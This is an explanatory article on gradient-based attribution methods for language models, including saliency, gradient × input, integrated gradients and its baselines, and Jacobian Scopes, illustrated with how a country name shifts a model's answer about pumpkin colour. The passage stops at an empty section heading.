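# Gradient-based attribution of language model outputs to their prompts, and its use for measuring cultural cues

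## What it means to attribute a model's output to its prompt

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and continues it. Attribution methods give each part of the prompt an attribution score, a number for how much that part contributed to the continuation. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) survey the main families of these methods in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* and note that researchers commonly use them to debug failures and look for bias. Gradient-based methods compute the scores from derivatives, which measure how fast some number in the output would change if the model's internal representation of a prompt word changed a little.

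Such a score might explain why a model changes its answer when the prompt names a country. Most pumpkins in Japan are green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, and it answered "orange". When they asked what colour a pumpkin is in Japan, it answered "green". The mention of Japan evidently changed the answer, so a good attribution method should give it a large score with the right sign.

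### From tokens to probabilities

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. For example, one tokenizer can split "spending" into "_sp" and "ending" (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023, *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*). Each token in the vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers, often thousands long, stored as a row in a large table. The model looks up the embeddings of the prompt's tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position.

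At the last position the model converts its final list of numbers into one score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities for the next token:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The model chooses a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

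Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits carry meaning. If the logit of "green" is 1 higher than that of "orange", the model gives "green" $e$ (about 2.7) times the probability of "orange". *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026), which traces models' errors back to their prompts, treats a logit difference of 1 as the smallest preference worth explaining.

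### The gradient

The analyst first picks the single number to explain, the target score $F$. Suppose it is the logit of "green". The gradient of $F$ at a token's embedding is a list of rates, one per dimension, and each rate is how fast $F$ would rise if that dimension alone increased slightly. For a small nudge $\delta$ to the embedding $x$, with gradient $g$,

$$F(x + \delta) \approx F(x) + g \cdot \delta$$

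Developers already compute similar derivatives in training, when they differentiate a model's error with respect to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and differentiates with respect to the input. This takes little computation, since a single backward pass through the network yields scores for every position in the prompt (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, *Jacobian Scopes*, 2026).

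We have to take the derivative with respect to the embedding because a token is only an entry number in a list. If "Japan" were entry 6,000, there would be no entry 6,000.1, and entry 6,001 could be an unrelated token. Embeddings vary continuously, so calculus works on them, but a slightly changed embedding usually doesn't correspond to any word.

A second problem is that a gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to an embedding, while people who edit a prompt delete or replace whole words. Suppose the score for "green" rises steeply as the embedding moves from a blank token toward "Japan", then levels off before reaching it. The gradient at "Japan" is close to zero, even though blanking out the word would lower the score. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the gap between a tangent, the slope at one point, and a secant, the slope of the line joining two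 points. The method runs the model with and without the chosen tokens and carries secant slopes backward, so that the token scores add up to the measured change. Plain gradient methods use the tangent, and integrated gradients average many tangents along a path.

### One score per token

A gradient still holds thousands of numbers for each token, and people can't interpret single embedding dimensions. *Distilling neural networks into skipgram-level decision lists* (2020) lists three common ways of pooling these numbers into one: adding up the gradient's entries, taking the gradient's length (its L2 norm), or taking the dot product of the gradient with the embedding, which is called gradient × input. An invented example with only three dimensions shows how much the results can differ.

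| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Sum | L2 norm | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | (1, 2, 1) | (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| pumpkin | (2, 1, −1) | (0.3, −0.6, 0.1) | −0.2 | 0.68 | −0.1 |

"Pumpkin" matters more by the norm, but "Japan" matters far more by gradient × input, which has "pumpkin" counting slightly against the answer. The norm tracks the largest change in $F$ that a small nudge of fixed size to the token's embedding could produce. It is never negative, so it cannot separate a token that favours "green" from one that works against it. Gradient × input keeps the sign, and is a first-order estimate of how much $F$ would fall if the token's embedding shrank to zero. The plain sum also has a sign, but it measures the effect of raising every dimension by the same amount, and there is little reason to care about that direction.

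Attribution methods disagree in this way on real models too. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) applied four methods to one sentence from a film-review dataset, using a classifier built on the older model BERT. The gradient norm gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, gradient × input gave it the lowest, and integrated gradients put it in the middle.

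Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, measured the effect of pooling more systematically. They gave multilingual classifiers the same sentences in English and four other languages, then checked whether matching words received similar scores. To score each token, they multiplied its gradient and embedding dimension by dimension and pooled the products. Averaging the products, which ranks tokens exactly as the dot product does, gave a rank correlation across languages of about 0.06, while taking their L2 norm gave 0.72.

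Agreement between translations is weak evidence that a score reflects the model's reasoning, because a score that was merely high for rare words would probably agree across languages too. The case for norms is therefore weaker than it looks. Norms also drop the sign, which is hard to do without in a question about culture, where the point is to learn whether "Japan" pushed the answer towards "green" or away from it.

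### The target decides the question

A model with available gradients might answer "green" to the prompt "What color is a pumpkin in Japan? Please answer in one word."

An attribution that targets the logit of "green" explains why the model produced "green" at all, so it may assign much of the credit to words that have little to do with Japan. For example, "color" makes every colour word more likely, and "one word" favours a bare adjective. A higher logit for "green" also doesn't necessarily mean a higher probability, because the logit of "orange" may have risen just as much.

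To explain why the model predicts "green" rather than "orange", we can attribute the difference between their logits, $z_{green} - z_{orange}$, to the prompt. The gradient of a difference is the difference of the gradients, so anything that raises both logits equally cancels. If "color" contributes 2 to each logit, it contributes nothing to their difference, which can make the effect of "Japan" easier to see.

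*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) introduced this kind of target for language models. Its example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input tends to give most credit to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which does little more than show that a verb in "-ing" comes next. The contrastive score highlighted "dog" when "barking" was compared with "crying", and "stop" when it was compared with "walking". Yin and Neubig also tested both kinds of target on sentence pairs where a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter. The contrastive scores matched that word better overall, while the ordinary ones were not always better than random numbers. However, the analyst has to choose the alternative, and comparing "green" with "brown" could produce a different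 ranking.

A third target is the log-probability of a whole answer, which suits replies whose meaning does not sit in one token. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ it is

$$F = \sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $t$. The analyst holds the answer fixed and asks how the prompt supports all of it. Suppose the reply was "Pumpkins in Japan are usually green." Words in the prompt now earn credit for the phrasing as well as for the colour. There is a subtler complication. By the time the model reaches "green", its own reply already contains "Japan", and the model can draw on that copy. The prompt's "Japan" may then get little credit for the colour and a good deal for the earlier words.

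### Two neighbouring ideas

Attribution to the prompt is easy to confuse with attribution to training data, which looks for the documents that led a model to answer as it does. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes a method of the second type. The method also uses gradients and can score single tokens, but those tokens are in training samples. It might find a gardening page that mentions green pumpkins, but it would not show which words in the prompt led to the answer.

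Attention weights are easier to confuse with attributions, because they also give a number for each pair of tokens and produce similar heat maps. An attention weight measures how strongly one position reads from another inside one attention head, one of many such units in each layer, but not the size of what the head reads. Bau Lab's *Week 7* course notes add that information from different tokens mixes as it moves up the layers, so a weight in a late layer may point to a position that already contains information from many words.

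Attention weights contain some usable signal. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that averaging the weights over all heads can be quite inaccurate. They improved the scores with evidence from outside the attention weights, using the effects of removing random parts of the context to learn how much each head should count. The resulting scores performed about as well as methods that repeat many removals for every new example.

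### Who can compute a gradient

Gradient attribution is a white-box measure, meaning it needs the model's weights, activations or gradients. A black-box measure needs only prompts and outputs. The simplest black-box attribution deletes one token, runs the model again and compares the results. Doing this for every token in a 500-token prompt takes 500 extra runs. If a service returns text but no probabilities, the analyst must also repeat each question many times and count the answers.

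Anyone with suitable hardware can compute gradients for an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights. A closed model's developer can compute them too, but its ordinary users cannot. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore judged GPT-4o by its answers and examined the internals of only Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. Outside researchers cannot compute the gradient behind GPT-4o's "green". They can look for an open-weight model that behaves the same way, but the behaviour may have a different cause in that model.

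### Faithfulness and the deletion test

Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they reflect what the model used. Zaman and Belinkov contrast this with plausibility, which is agreement with human reasoning. A heat map that highlights "Japan" looks plausible whether or not the model used that word. The usual check for faithfulness is a deletion test, which removes or masks tokens in order of their scores and records how the output changes. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, for example, remove the $k$ highest-scoring pieces of the prompt and measure how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. If the scores are faithful, removing "Japan" should lower the log-probability of "green" more than removing "please". A known weakness of the test is that deletion can leave a broken sentence, such as "What color is a pumpkin in?", of a kind that rarely appears in training data, and some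 of the fall may come from the broken grammar.

### Explicit and implicit cultural cues

A cultural cue is a part of a prompt that signals a culture. "In Japan" and "I am from Japan" are explicit cues. A name, a dish or a dialect is an implicit cue, and so is the language of the question, which was the only cue in the prompt when GPT-4o answered "orange". Veselovsky and colleagues compared the two kinds by putting a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" before some questions and asking others in Turkish without mentioning the country. Most of the models they tested picked the locally appropriate answer clearly more often with the explicit sentence. Adding a single culturally specific word before the question, such as a local dish, currency or city, closed much of the gap.

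Cultural cues differ in how easily attribution methods can isolate them. The name of a country or dish occupies a few tokens, which a gradient method can score and a deletion test can remove. The language of a prompt involves every token, so there is no single word to score, and deleting the cue would delete the question too.

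## Integrated gradients and the simpler methods it was meant to correct

An analyst who wants a score for "Japan" in the pumpkin question can choose among several gradient methods. Researchers developed the main ones between 2013 and 2017, mostly on image classifiers, and later methods address faults in earlier ones. For text, token embeddings take the place of pixels.

### Saliency and gradient × input

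Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know which pixels of a photograph mattered most to a classifier's score for a class such as "dog". In a linear model, which adds up the pixels with fixed weights, the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image the gradient supplies such weights. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of the gradient's entries and drew them as a picture, the saliency map. For a token with embedding $x_t$, the usual counterpart is the length of the gradient:

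$$s_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} F(x) \rVert$$

They differentiated the class's score before the softmax instead of its probability, because a fall in the other classes' scores is enough to raise that probability.

In the same notation, gradient × input is

$$s_t = x_t \cdot \nabla_{x_t} F(x)$$

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. The gradient is 1.05 for the first and 10 for the second, which is useful for deciding where to put the next euro. If the investor holds 100,000 in the first and 1,000 in the second, gradient × input gives 105,000 and 10,000, the amounts that each investment adds to the prediction. Ancona and colleagues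 call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. Questions about cultural cues are usually global, because people want to know how much "Japan" contributed rather than what a slightly stronger "Japan" would do.

Gradient × input is exact in a linear model, but in a nonlinear one it can badly understate or overstate a contribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-input example of understatement, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it saturates, meaning that it stays flat as $x$ increases further. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient and gradient × input both give $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ is the only input and the output has risen from 0 to 1.

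Gradient × input can overstate an input's contribution just past a threshold. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe a unit whose output is zero until its input reaches 10 and then rises with slope 1. At an input of 10.01 the output is 0.01, but gradient × input gives the input a score of 10.01, about a thousand times the output.

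### SmoothGrad

Saliency maps of photographs tend to look noisy, with bright pixels scattered over the background. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that the gradient itself jumps about at very small scales. They shifted an image by an amount too small for a person to see and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed a good deal along the way, while the classifier kept giving the right answer. Their remedy was to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

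$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla F(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues looked through 200 images and judged the smoothed maps more coherent than those from plain or integrated gradients. This is weak evidence that the smoothed maps are more faithful, because a map can look coherent without reflecting what the network did, and they had no ground truth to compare the maps with.

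SmoothGrad works on text if the analyst adds the noise to the embeddings. But its samples stay close to the input, so it can do little to correct saturation. In the one-input example above, noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 around $x = 2$ would almost never reach the region below 1, where the function has a slope.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults of the attribution method from faults of the model and from oddities of the altered inputs. They therefore started with properties that any good method should have, which they called axioms, and looked for a method that satisfied them.

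Sensitivity has two parts. If the input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model's outputs differ too, that feature must get a non-zero score. A feature that the function does not depend on must get a score of zero. Gradients fail the first part whenever the function saturates. Implementation invariance requires that two networks which compute the same function get the same scores, even if they are wired differently. Gradients satisfy this requirement, and so does SmoothGrad, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed to address saturation, violates it. Much as DeltaTrace does, DeepLIFT carries slopes backward through the network, using secants measured between the baseline and the input. The chain rule does not generally hold for secants, so the scores can depend on the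 wiring.

Completeness requires the attribution scores to add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the target score at the input minus the target score at the baseline $x'$. It implies the first part of sensitivity, because if the input and baseline differ in only one feature, that feature must receive the whole difference.

Integrated gradients (IG) satisfy all of these. The method moves every token's embedding at once along a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

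$$\mathrm{IG}_t = (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_t} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the target score a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_t (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \nabla_{x_t} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

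The same argument works for a curved path, so completeness alone is not a reason to choose the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem from the economics of cost sharing, which shows that only path methods always satisfy implementation invariance, the second part of sensitivity, completeness and linearity. Linearity means, for example, that the scores for $z_{green} - z_{orange}$ equal the scores for "green" minus those for "orange". They then prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with interchangeable roles and equal values. These results narrow the choice of method but do not show that the chosen method's scores are faithful, and later impossibility theorems limit what completeness and linearity can guarantee.

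A computer replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ steps:

1. Look up the prompt's embeddings $x$, and choose a baseline $x'$ with one vector for each token position.
2. For each $k$ from 1 to $m$, form the blend $x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x')$.
3. Run the model on each blend and compute the gradient of the target score at every position. The target stays the same throughout, even where the model would now predict some other word.
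4. Average the $m$ gradients at each position.
5. Take the dot product of each average with $x_t - x'_t$. This is the token's score.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with $F(x) - F(x')$. If they disagree by too much, repeat with a larger $m$.

Each step takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because that system was so far from linear. Liu and colleagues timed a short translation prompt on one graphics card at 0.069 seconds for the forward pass and 0.027 for the backward pass. At that rate, 300 steps run one after another take about 29 seconds, while gradient × input takes about 0.1 seconds. But the number of steps does not depend on the number of tokens, so on a long prompt IG can need fewer runs than deleting the tokens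 one by one.

### Redundant cues and joint cues

Two small functions illustrate the effect of the averaging. Each has two inputs, both set to 1, with a baseline of 0 for both. A 1 can represent a cue's presence in the prompt and a 0 its absence.

The first function is $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. Either input is enough to bring the output to its maximum, so the two are redundant, like "Osaka" and "Japan" in "I live in Osaka, Japan". With both present, $x_1 + x_2$ is 2. The function is flat above 1, so the gradient and gradient × input are both zero. Removing one input also changes nothing, because the other still holds the output at 1. All three methods therefore give each input a score of zero, even though removing both inputs takes the output from 1 to 0. Shrikumar and colleagues used a similar small network to show that deleting inputs one at a time can fail in the same way as gradients.

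On the path from baseline to input, both values equal $\alpha$, and the function is $\min(1, 2\alpha)$. The gradient with respect to each value is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, so it averages 0.5. IG therefore gives each cue a score of 0.5, and the scores add up to the total change of 1.

The second function is $f = x_1 x_2$, which is zero unless both inputs are present. In "I live in Japan. What colour is a pumpkin here?", "Japan" names the place and "here" makes it relevant to the question, so the model may need both words to answer "green". The gradient for each input is the value of the other, so gradient × input gives 1 to each. Removing either input also lowers the output by 1. Under both measures the attributions add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1. Along the path, the gradient for each input is $\alpha$, which averages 0.5, so IG again gives 0.5 to each.

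| Measure, with both inputs at 1 | $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$ | $x_1 x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient × input | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Drop after removing one input | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| IG from a baseline of 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

IG's scores add up to the right total in both cases, but they are identical for redundant cues and for cues that work only together. If "Osaka" and "Japan" are redundant, hiding one has no effect, while hiding "here" in the other prompt might change the answer completely. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explain interactions between inputs. Deleting the cues one at a time and then together distinguishes the two cases, and takes only three extra runs for two cues.

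IG doesn't guarantee equal sharing either. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 3$, the output equals $x_1$ all along the path, so IG gives $x_1$ the full 1 and $x_2$ nothing. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added, and gives each one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

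The product function also shows how the number of steps affects accuracy. With $m$ steps, the rule in the list above gives each input $(m+1)/(2m)$. Four steps give 0.625 each, a total of 1.25 where the true total is 1. Twenty steps bring the total to 1.05 and a hundred to 1.01. The comparison in step 6 would reveal the error at four steps, but it checks only the arithmetic. Completeness holds for every baseline, so the total would match even if the baseline made no sense.

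### Choosing a baseline

In image recognition, a black image is a reasonable stand-in for the absence of an object. Text has no obvious equivalent, and the choice of stand-in can greatly change the scores.

Suppose that in the pumpkin question the logit of "green" exceeds that of "orange" by 2, and that this difference becomes −1 when "Japan" is replaced with a filler token, −3 with "France" and 1.5 with "Korea". (The numbers are invented.) If the baseline differs from the prompt only in that token, completeness makes the score of "Japan" equal to the total change in the logit difference, regardless of how the difference varies along the path. The score is therefore 3 against the filler, 5 against "France" and 0.5 against "Korea". All three scores are correct, but each measures the effect of "Japan" relative to a different token.

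IG is also unnecessary in this special case, because two runs of the model give the same number. The averaging is worth the extra computation only when the baseline changes several tokens at once and the analyst wants to divide the total among them. This is normal, since most users replace the whole prompt, or all of it except a few formatting tokens.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues originally recommended a baseline with a zero vector at every position. They acknowledged that no word has that embedding, but argued that the baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, which makes zero the extreme case of an unimportant word. Gradient × input implicitly uses the same baseline, since it estimates the effect of shrinking an embedding to zero.

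Liu and colleagues tested the zero baseline on Llama 3.2, a small open-weight model from Meta, using a prompt for which the model predicted that a person was "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted "Columbia", which they considered the decisive word. IG with 20 steps shifted much of the credit to the first few tokens. At the individual steps near the zero end of the path, gradients were very large and concentrated on the earliest positions. They put this down to attention sinks, the tendency of many language models to direct a lot of attention to the start of a text regardless of its content. In the middle of the path, function words such as "and" often had the highest scores.

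The large gradients probably also have a simpler cause. Models of this type rescale each embedding to a standard length before the first layer uses it. An embedding at a hundredth of its normal size is therefore scaled back up to almost normal, and a small change of fixed size affects the result far more than it would for a full-size embedding. Liu and colleagues also scored each token by a norm instead of the signed sum in the formula above, so large entries with opposite signs could not cancel. Their example is a good reason to inspect the individual steps, but signed scores might be less affected.

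They found a similar pattern in a larger deletion test, which used six small models, two datasets and the log-probability of the correct token. Gradient × input clearly outperformed IG in six of the twelve model and dataset combinations, performed about the same in five, and was clearly worse in one. On the smallest Gemma 3 model, the summary score for English passages was −1.56 for gradient × input and −0.69 for IG, where lower is better and random scores gave −0.42. *GrAInS* (2025), which uses attribution to find influential tokens before steering a model's behaviour, reports that IG gave the most reliable scores for both text-only and vision-language models. The other methods it describes are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, not gradient × input, so its finding is compatible with the deletion results. Together, the findings suggest that IG's extra passes do not reliably produce a better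 ranking than gradient × input in current language models.

A padding token is a common alternative to a baseline of zeros. Developers use it to fill out short texts in a batch, and it has its own embedding. But models normally ignore padding during training, so training does little to make it work as a blank input. Some models have no padding token, and the usual substitute, the end-of-text marker, carries a meaning.

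Bau Lab also lists the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary as an option, which may be closer to real words than zero is but still isn't the embedding of any actual word.

For models that learn by filling in hidden words, the embedding of the mask token is a better baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) works with a diffusion language model, which learns to predict masked tokens at any position, so the mask's embedding comes to represent missing information. The paper contrasts this with ordinary next-token models, for which both zeros and padding lie outside anything seen in training. Even with a mask, only the two ends of the path are likely to resemble training inputs, and a point between them, such as an equal blend of the embeddings for the mask and "Japan", probably does not.

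The baseline for IG can also be a real word, or even a complete neutral prompt. Miglani and colleagues recommend replacements that keep the text natural, such as one city for another, when they measure the effect of swapping words, and the same idea applies to IG. This suits cultural cues because it makes the comparison explicit, but the replacement must have the same number of tokens as the original, and someone must decide which country is neutral.

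### Paths that stay near real words

Even when the words at both ends of the straight line are sensible, the points between them are blends that match no word, and the model's gradients there may have little to do with how it handles language. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path of points close to real words.

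Their procedure starts from the word in the prompt and picks one of its nearest neighbours in the embedding space as an anchor. Every dimension of the path must move steadily towards the baseline, so the procedure adjusts any dimension of the anchor that doesn't. The adjusted anchor becomes the next point on the path, and the procedure repeats from there. One version picks the neighbour that needs the smallest adjustment, and the other picks the one with the most dimensions that need no adjustment. The token's score is the gradient times the distance covered, summed over all the steps. Completeness holds in principle for such a path, although the steps have to be short for the sum to be accurate.

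Sanyal and Ren tested discretized IG on three classifiers from the BERT family, each trained on three sets of film reviews. It did better than IG and the other gradient methods in eight of the nine combinations. For the classifier DistilBERT on short reviews, masking the top fifth of words lowered the log-probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.95 with IG and 1.22 with the smallest-adjustment version. The average distance from path points to the nearest real word fell from 0.34 to 0.23.

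The ninth combination, the classifier RoBERTa on long reviews, casts some doubt on the explanation. The new path again stayed much closer to real words, with the distance falling from 0.71 to 0.48, but the deletion result got slightly worse, from −0.73 to −0.68. Evidently, staying closer to real words isn't enough to improve the deletion result. The neighbours of "Japan" are probably other countries and Japanese cities, so part of the score for "Japan" would come from gradients in sentences about those places.

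In the same experiments, ordinary IG beat gradient × input on this deletion measure in seven of nine combinations. IG therefore had an advantage in these older classifiers that Liu and colleagues mostly did not find in next-token models.

Two later variants change the path in other ways. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) first places evenly spaced points on the straight line and then finds the word nearest to each, which keeps the path close to the line. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) moves one word at a time along a straight line between the baseline and its true value, and leaves the other words unchanged, so the model always sees a mostly intact sentence. But because only one word moves, the fundamental theorem of calculus makes its total attribution equal to the drop in the target score when that word is replaced with the baseline token. Before any rescaling,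 the scores are therefore the same as those from deleting one word at a time, and they are also zero for both of the redundant cues in $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$.

### Averaging over many baselines

If no single baseline is right, an analyst can average over several. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes a new path for IG, reviews several such attempts and traces the problem to the different notions of "missing" that baselines represent. The best-known method is expected gradients, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues introduced in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) to avoid a side effect of fixed baselines. When the baseline is a black picture, black pixels always score zero because they don't differ from it, even if the object being shown is black.

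Averaging full IG scores over hundreds of baselines would be slow. Erion and colleagues noticed that the average over baselines and the average along the path can be a single average over random draws:

$$s_t = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \Big[ (x_t - x'_t) \cdot \nabla_{x_t} F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big) \Big]$$

To estimate it, the analyst draws a baseline $x'$ from a collection $D$ and a position $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The analyst then computes the gradient at that point and multiplies it by the difference between the input and the baseline. The score is the mean of this product over many draws. The scores add up to the target score at the input minus the average target score over the baselines. Software libraries usually offer this kind of sampling as GradientSHAP, named after SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values.

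Expected gradients beat IG on 17 of 18 benchmark measures with artificial data, but often by a small margin. On one measure, expected gradients scored 3.73, IG 3.67 and plain gradients 0.10. The data consisted of correlated numerical features, so we can infer little about prompts from these results.

With text, the choice of baselines affects what the score measures. If the baselines are the same prompt with 50 other country names, the score of "Japan" measures how far the model's output for Japan differs from its average output for those countries. A list of mostly European countries would give a different score from a list of Japan's neighbours. If only the country name varies, running the model on all 50 prompts and subtracting the average output from the output for Japan gives the same score without gradients.

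### What Captum and Inseq compute

Most people who apply these methods to language models use one of two open-source libraries, Captum or Inseq. Captum, from Meta, covers many kinds of neural network. Inseq (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023) is designed for models that generate text and takes most of its attribution methods from Captum.

Captum computes gradients at the output of the embedding layer and pools the embedding dimensions into one score per token. If the user supplies an answer, the target score is the log-probability of that whole answer. Otherwise, Captum explains the model's most likely sequence.

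Inseq returns a table of attributions with a row for each input token and a column for each token of the answer. Users can include the words already generated among the inputs. For the reply "Pumpkins in Japan are usually green", the column for "green" then shows how much credit goes to the "Japan" in the question and how much to the one in the reply. Users can also supply their own answer, or use the difference in probability between two answers as the target.

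Both libraries leave the user to choose settings that affect the attribution scores. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026), a study of models that process both pictures and text, used Captum with eight steps. Its baseline kept the formatting tokens but replaced the user's text with padding and the picture with a black one, and its target was the logit of the model's own next token. It summed the signed values for each token, which preserves completeness, and then took absolute values to compare the text's share with the picture's. Sarti and colleagues instead increased the number of steps until the gap in the completeness check was below 0.05, but they pooled each token's values with an L2 norm, and norms do not add up to the change in the target score. The two sets of scores are not comparable, although both are called integrated gradients.

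Sarti and colleagues applied Inseq to a question much like the one about cultural cues. Turkish has a single pronoun, "o", for "he", "she" and "it", so a translator into English has to pick one. They had a model translate the Turkish sentence for "He/she is a …" with each of 49 occupations, and scored how much the occupation and the Turkish pronoun contributed to the English pronoun. The model chose "she" only five times. They then compared the scores with the share of women in each occupation, taken from American labour statistics. The occupation word tended to score higher for occupations with a more lopsided gender balance when scored with the plain gradient (a rank correlation of 0.25) or gradient × input (0.22). For IG the correlation was 0.09, too weak to distinguish from chance.

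They also compared the translation with "she" against the translation with "he". The strongest correlation, −0.44, came from the difference in the pronoun's probability, which needs no gradients. None of the attribution scores had a correlation above 0.23 in magnitude. A correlation with American job statistics is an indirect test of a model that translates Turkish, and it cannot show which score was most faithful. But the analysts wanted to know how strongly an occupation pulls the model towards one pronoun, and the output probabilities were more useful for that.

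## Jacobian Scopes and attribution graphs: methods for generated text

Applying an attribution method for image classifiers to a language model requires two extra decisions. The first is which aspect of the output to explain, because a language model gives a probability for every token in its vocabulary, while a classifier gives one answer, such as "dog". The second is how to treat generated tokens, because each token the model selects becomes part of its next input, while all of an image classifier's input comes from outside the model.

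Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates the second decision with a translation. A model turns "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". If the French words already written can receive scores, "Le chien est" gets much of the credit for "noir", because those words help predict it. If only the prompt can receive scores, the credit goes to "black". Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the first might conclude that the English sentence hardly mattered. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy.

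To measure the effect, Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE, a small open-weight model, as it answered 120 factual questions. By absolute value, 29% of the attribution went to the model's own earlier words, 25% to the question, 10% to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question), and 36% to formatting tokens. Nguyen then gave the model's words the same embeddings in the baseline as in the real input, which forces their scores to zero. This also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings before and after the change had a correlation of 0.63, and only about half of the top five tokens stayed the same.

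### The Jacobian

The first decision, about what to explain, is the subject of Jacobian Scopes. At the last position of the text, a language model's final layer produces a list of numbers $y$, the final hidden state. The model multiplies it by a large matrix $W$ to get the logits, $z = Wy$. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in $W$, so the logit of "green" is $w_{green} \cdot y$. Liu and colleagues start from the Jacobian of $y$ with respect to the embedding $x_t$ of one prompt token:

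$$J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t}$$

This is a table of derivatives. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number in $y$ rises as the $j$-th number in the embedding rises. If both lists have 2,048 numbers, the table has about four million entries for each token, and computing it in full takes 2,048 backward passes.

Liu and colleagues avoid most of this work by choosing one direction $v$ in the space of hidden states and following only the movement along it:

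$$\mathrm{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

A single backward pass from $v \cdot y$ is enough, because the score is simply the gradient norm of that number.

The suite contains three methods, which differ only in $v$:

| Method | Direction $v$ | Number it differentiates | Cost after the forward pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Scope | $w_{target}$, the chosen token's row in $W$ | the logit of that token | one backward pass |
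| Fisher Scope | $u_1$, the direction that changes the probabilities most | $u_1 \cdot y$ | finding $u_1$, then one backward pass |
| Temperature Scope | $\hat{y}$, the hidden state scaled to length 1 | the length of $y$ | one backward pass |

### Semantic Scope

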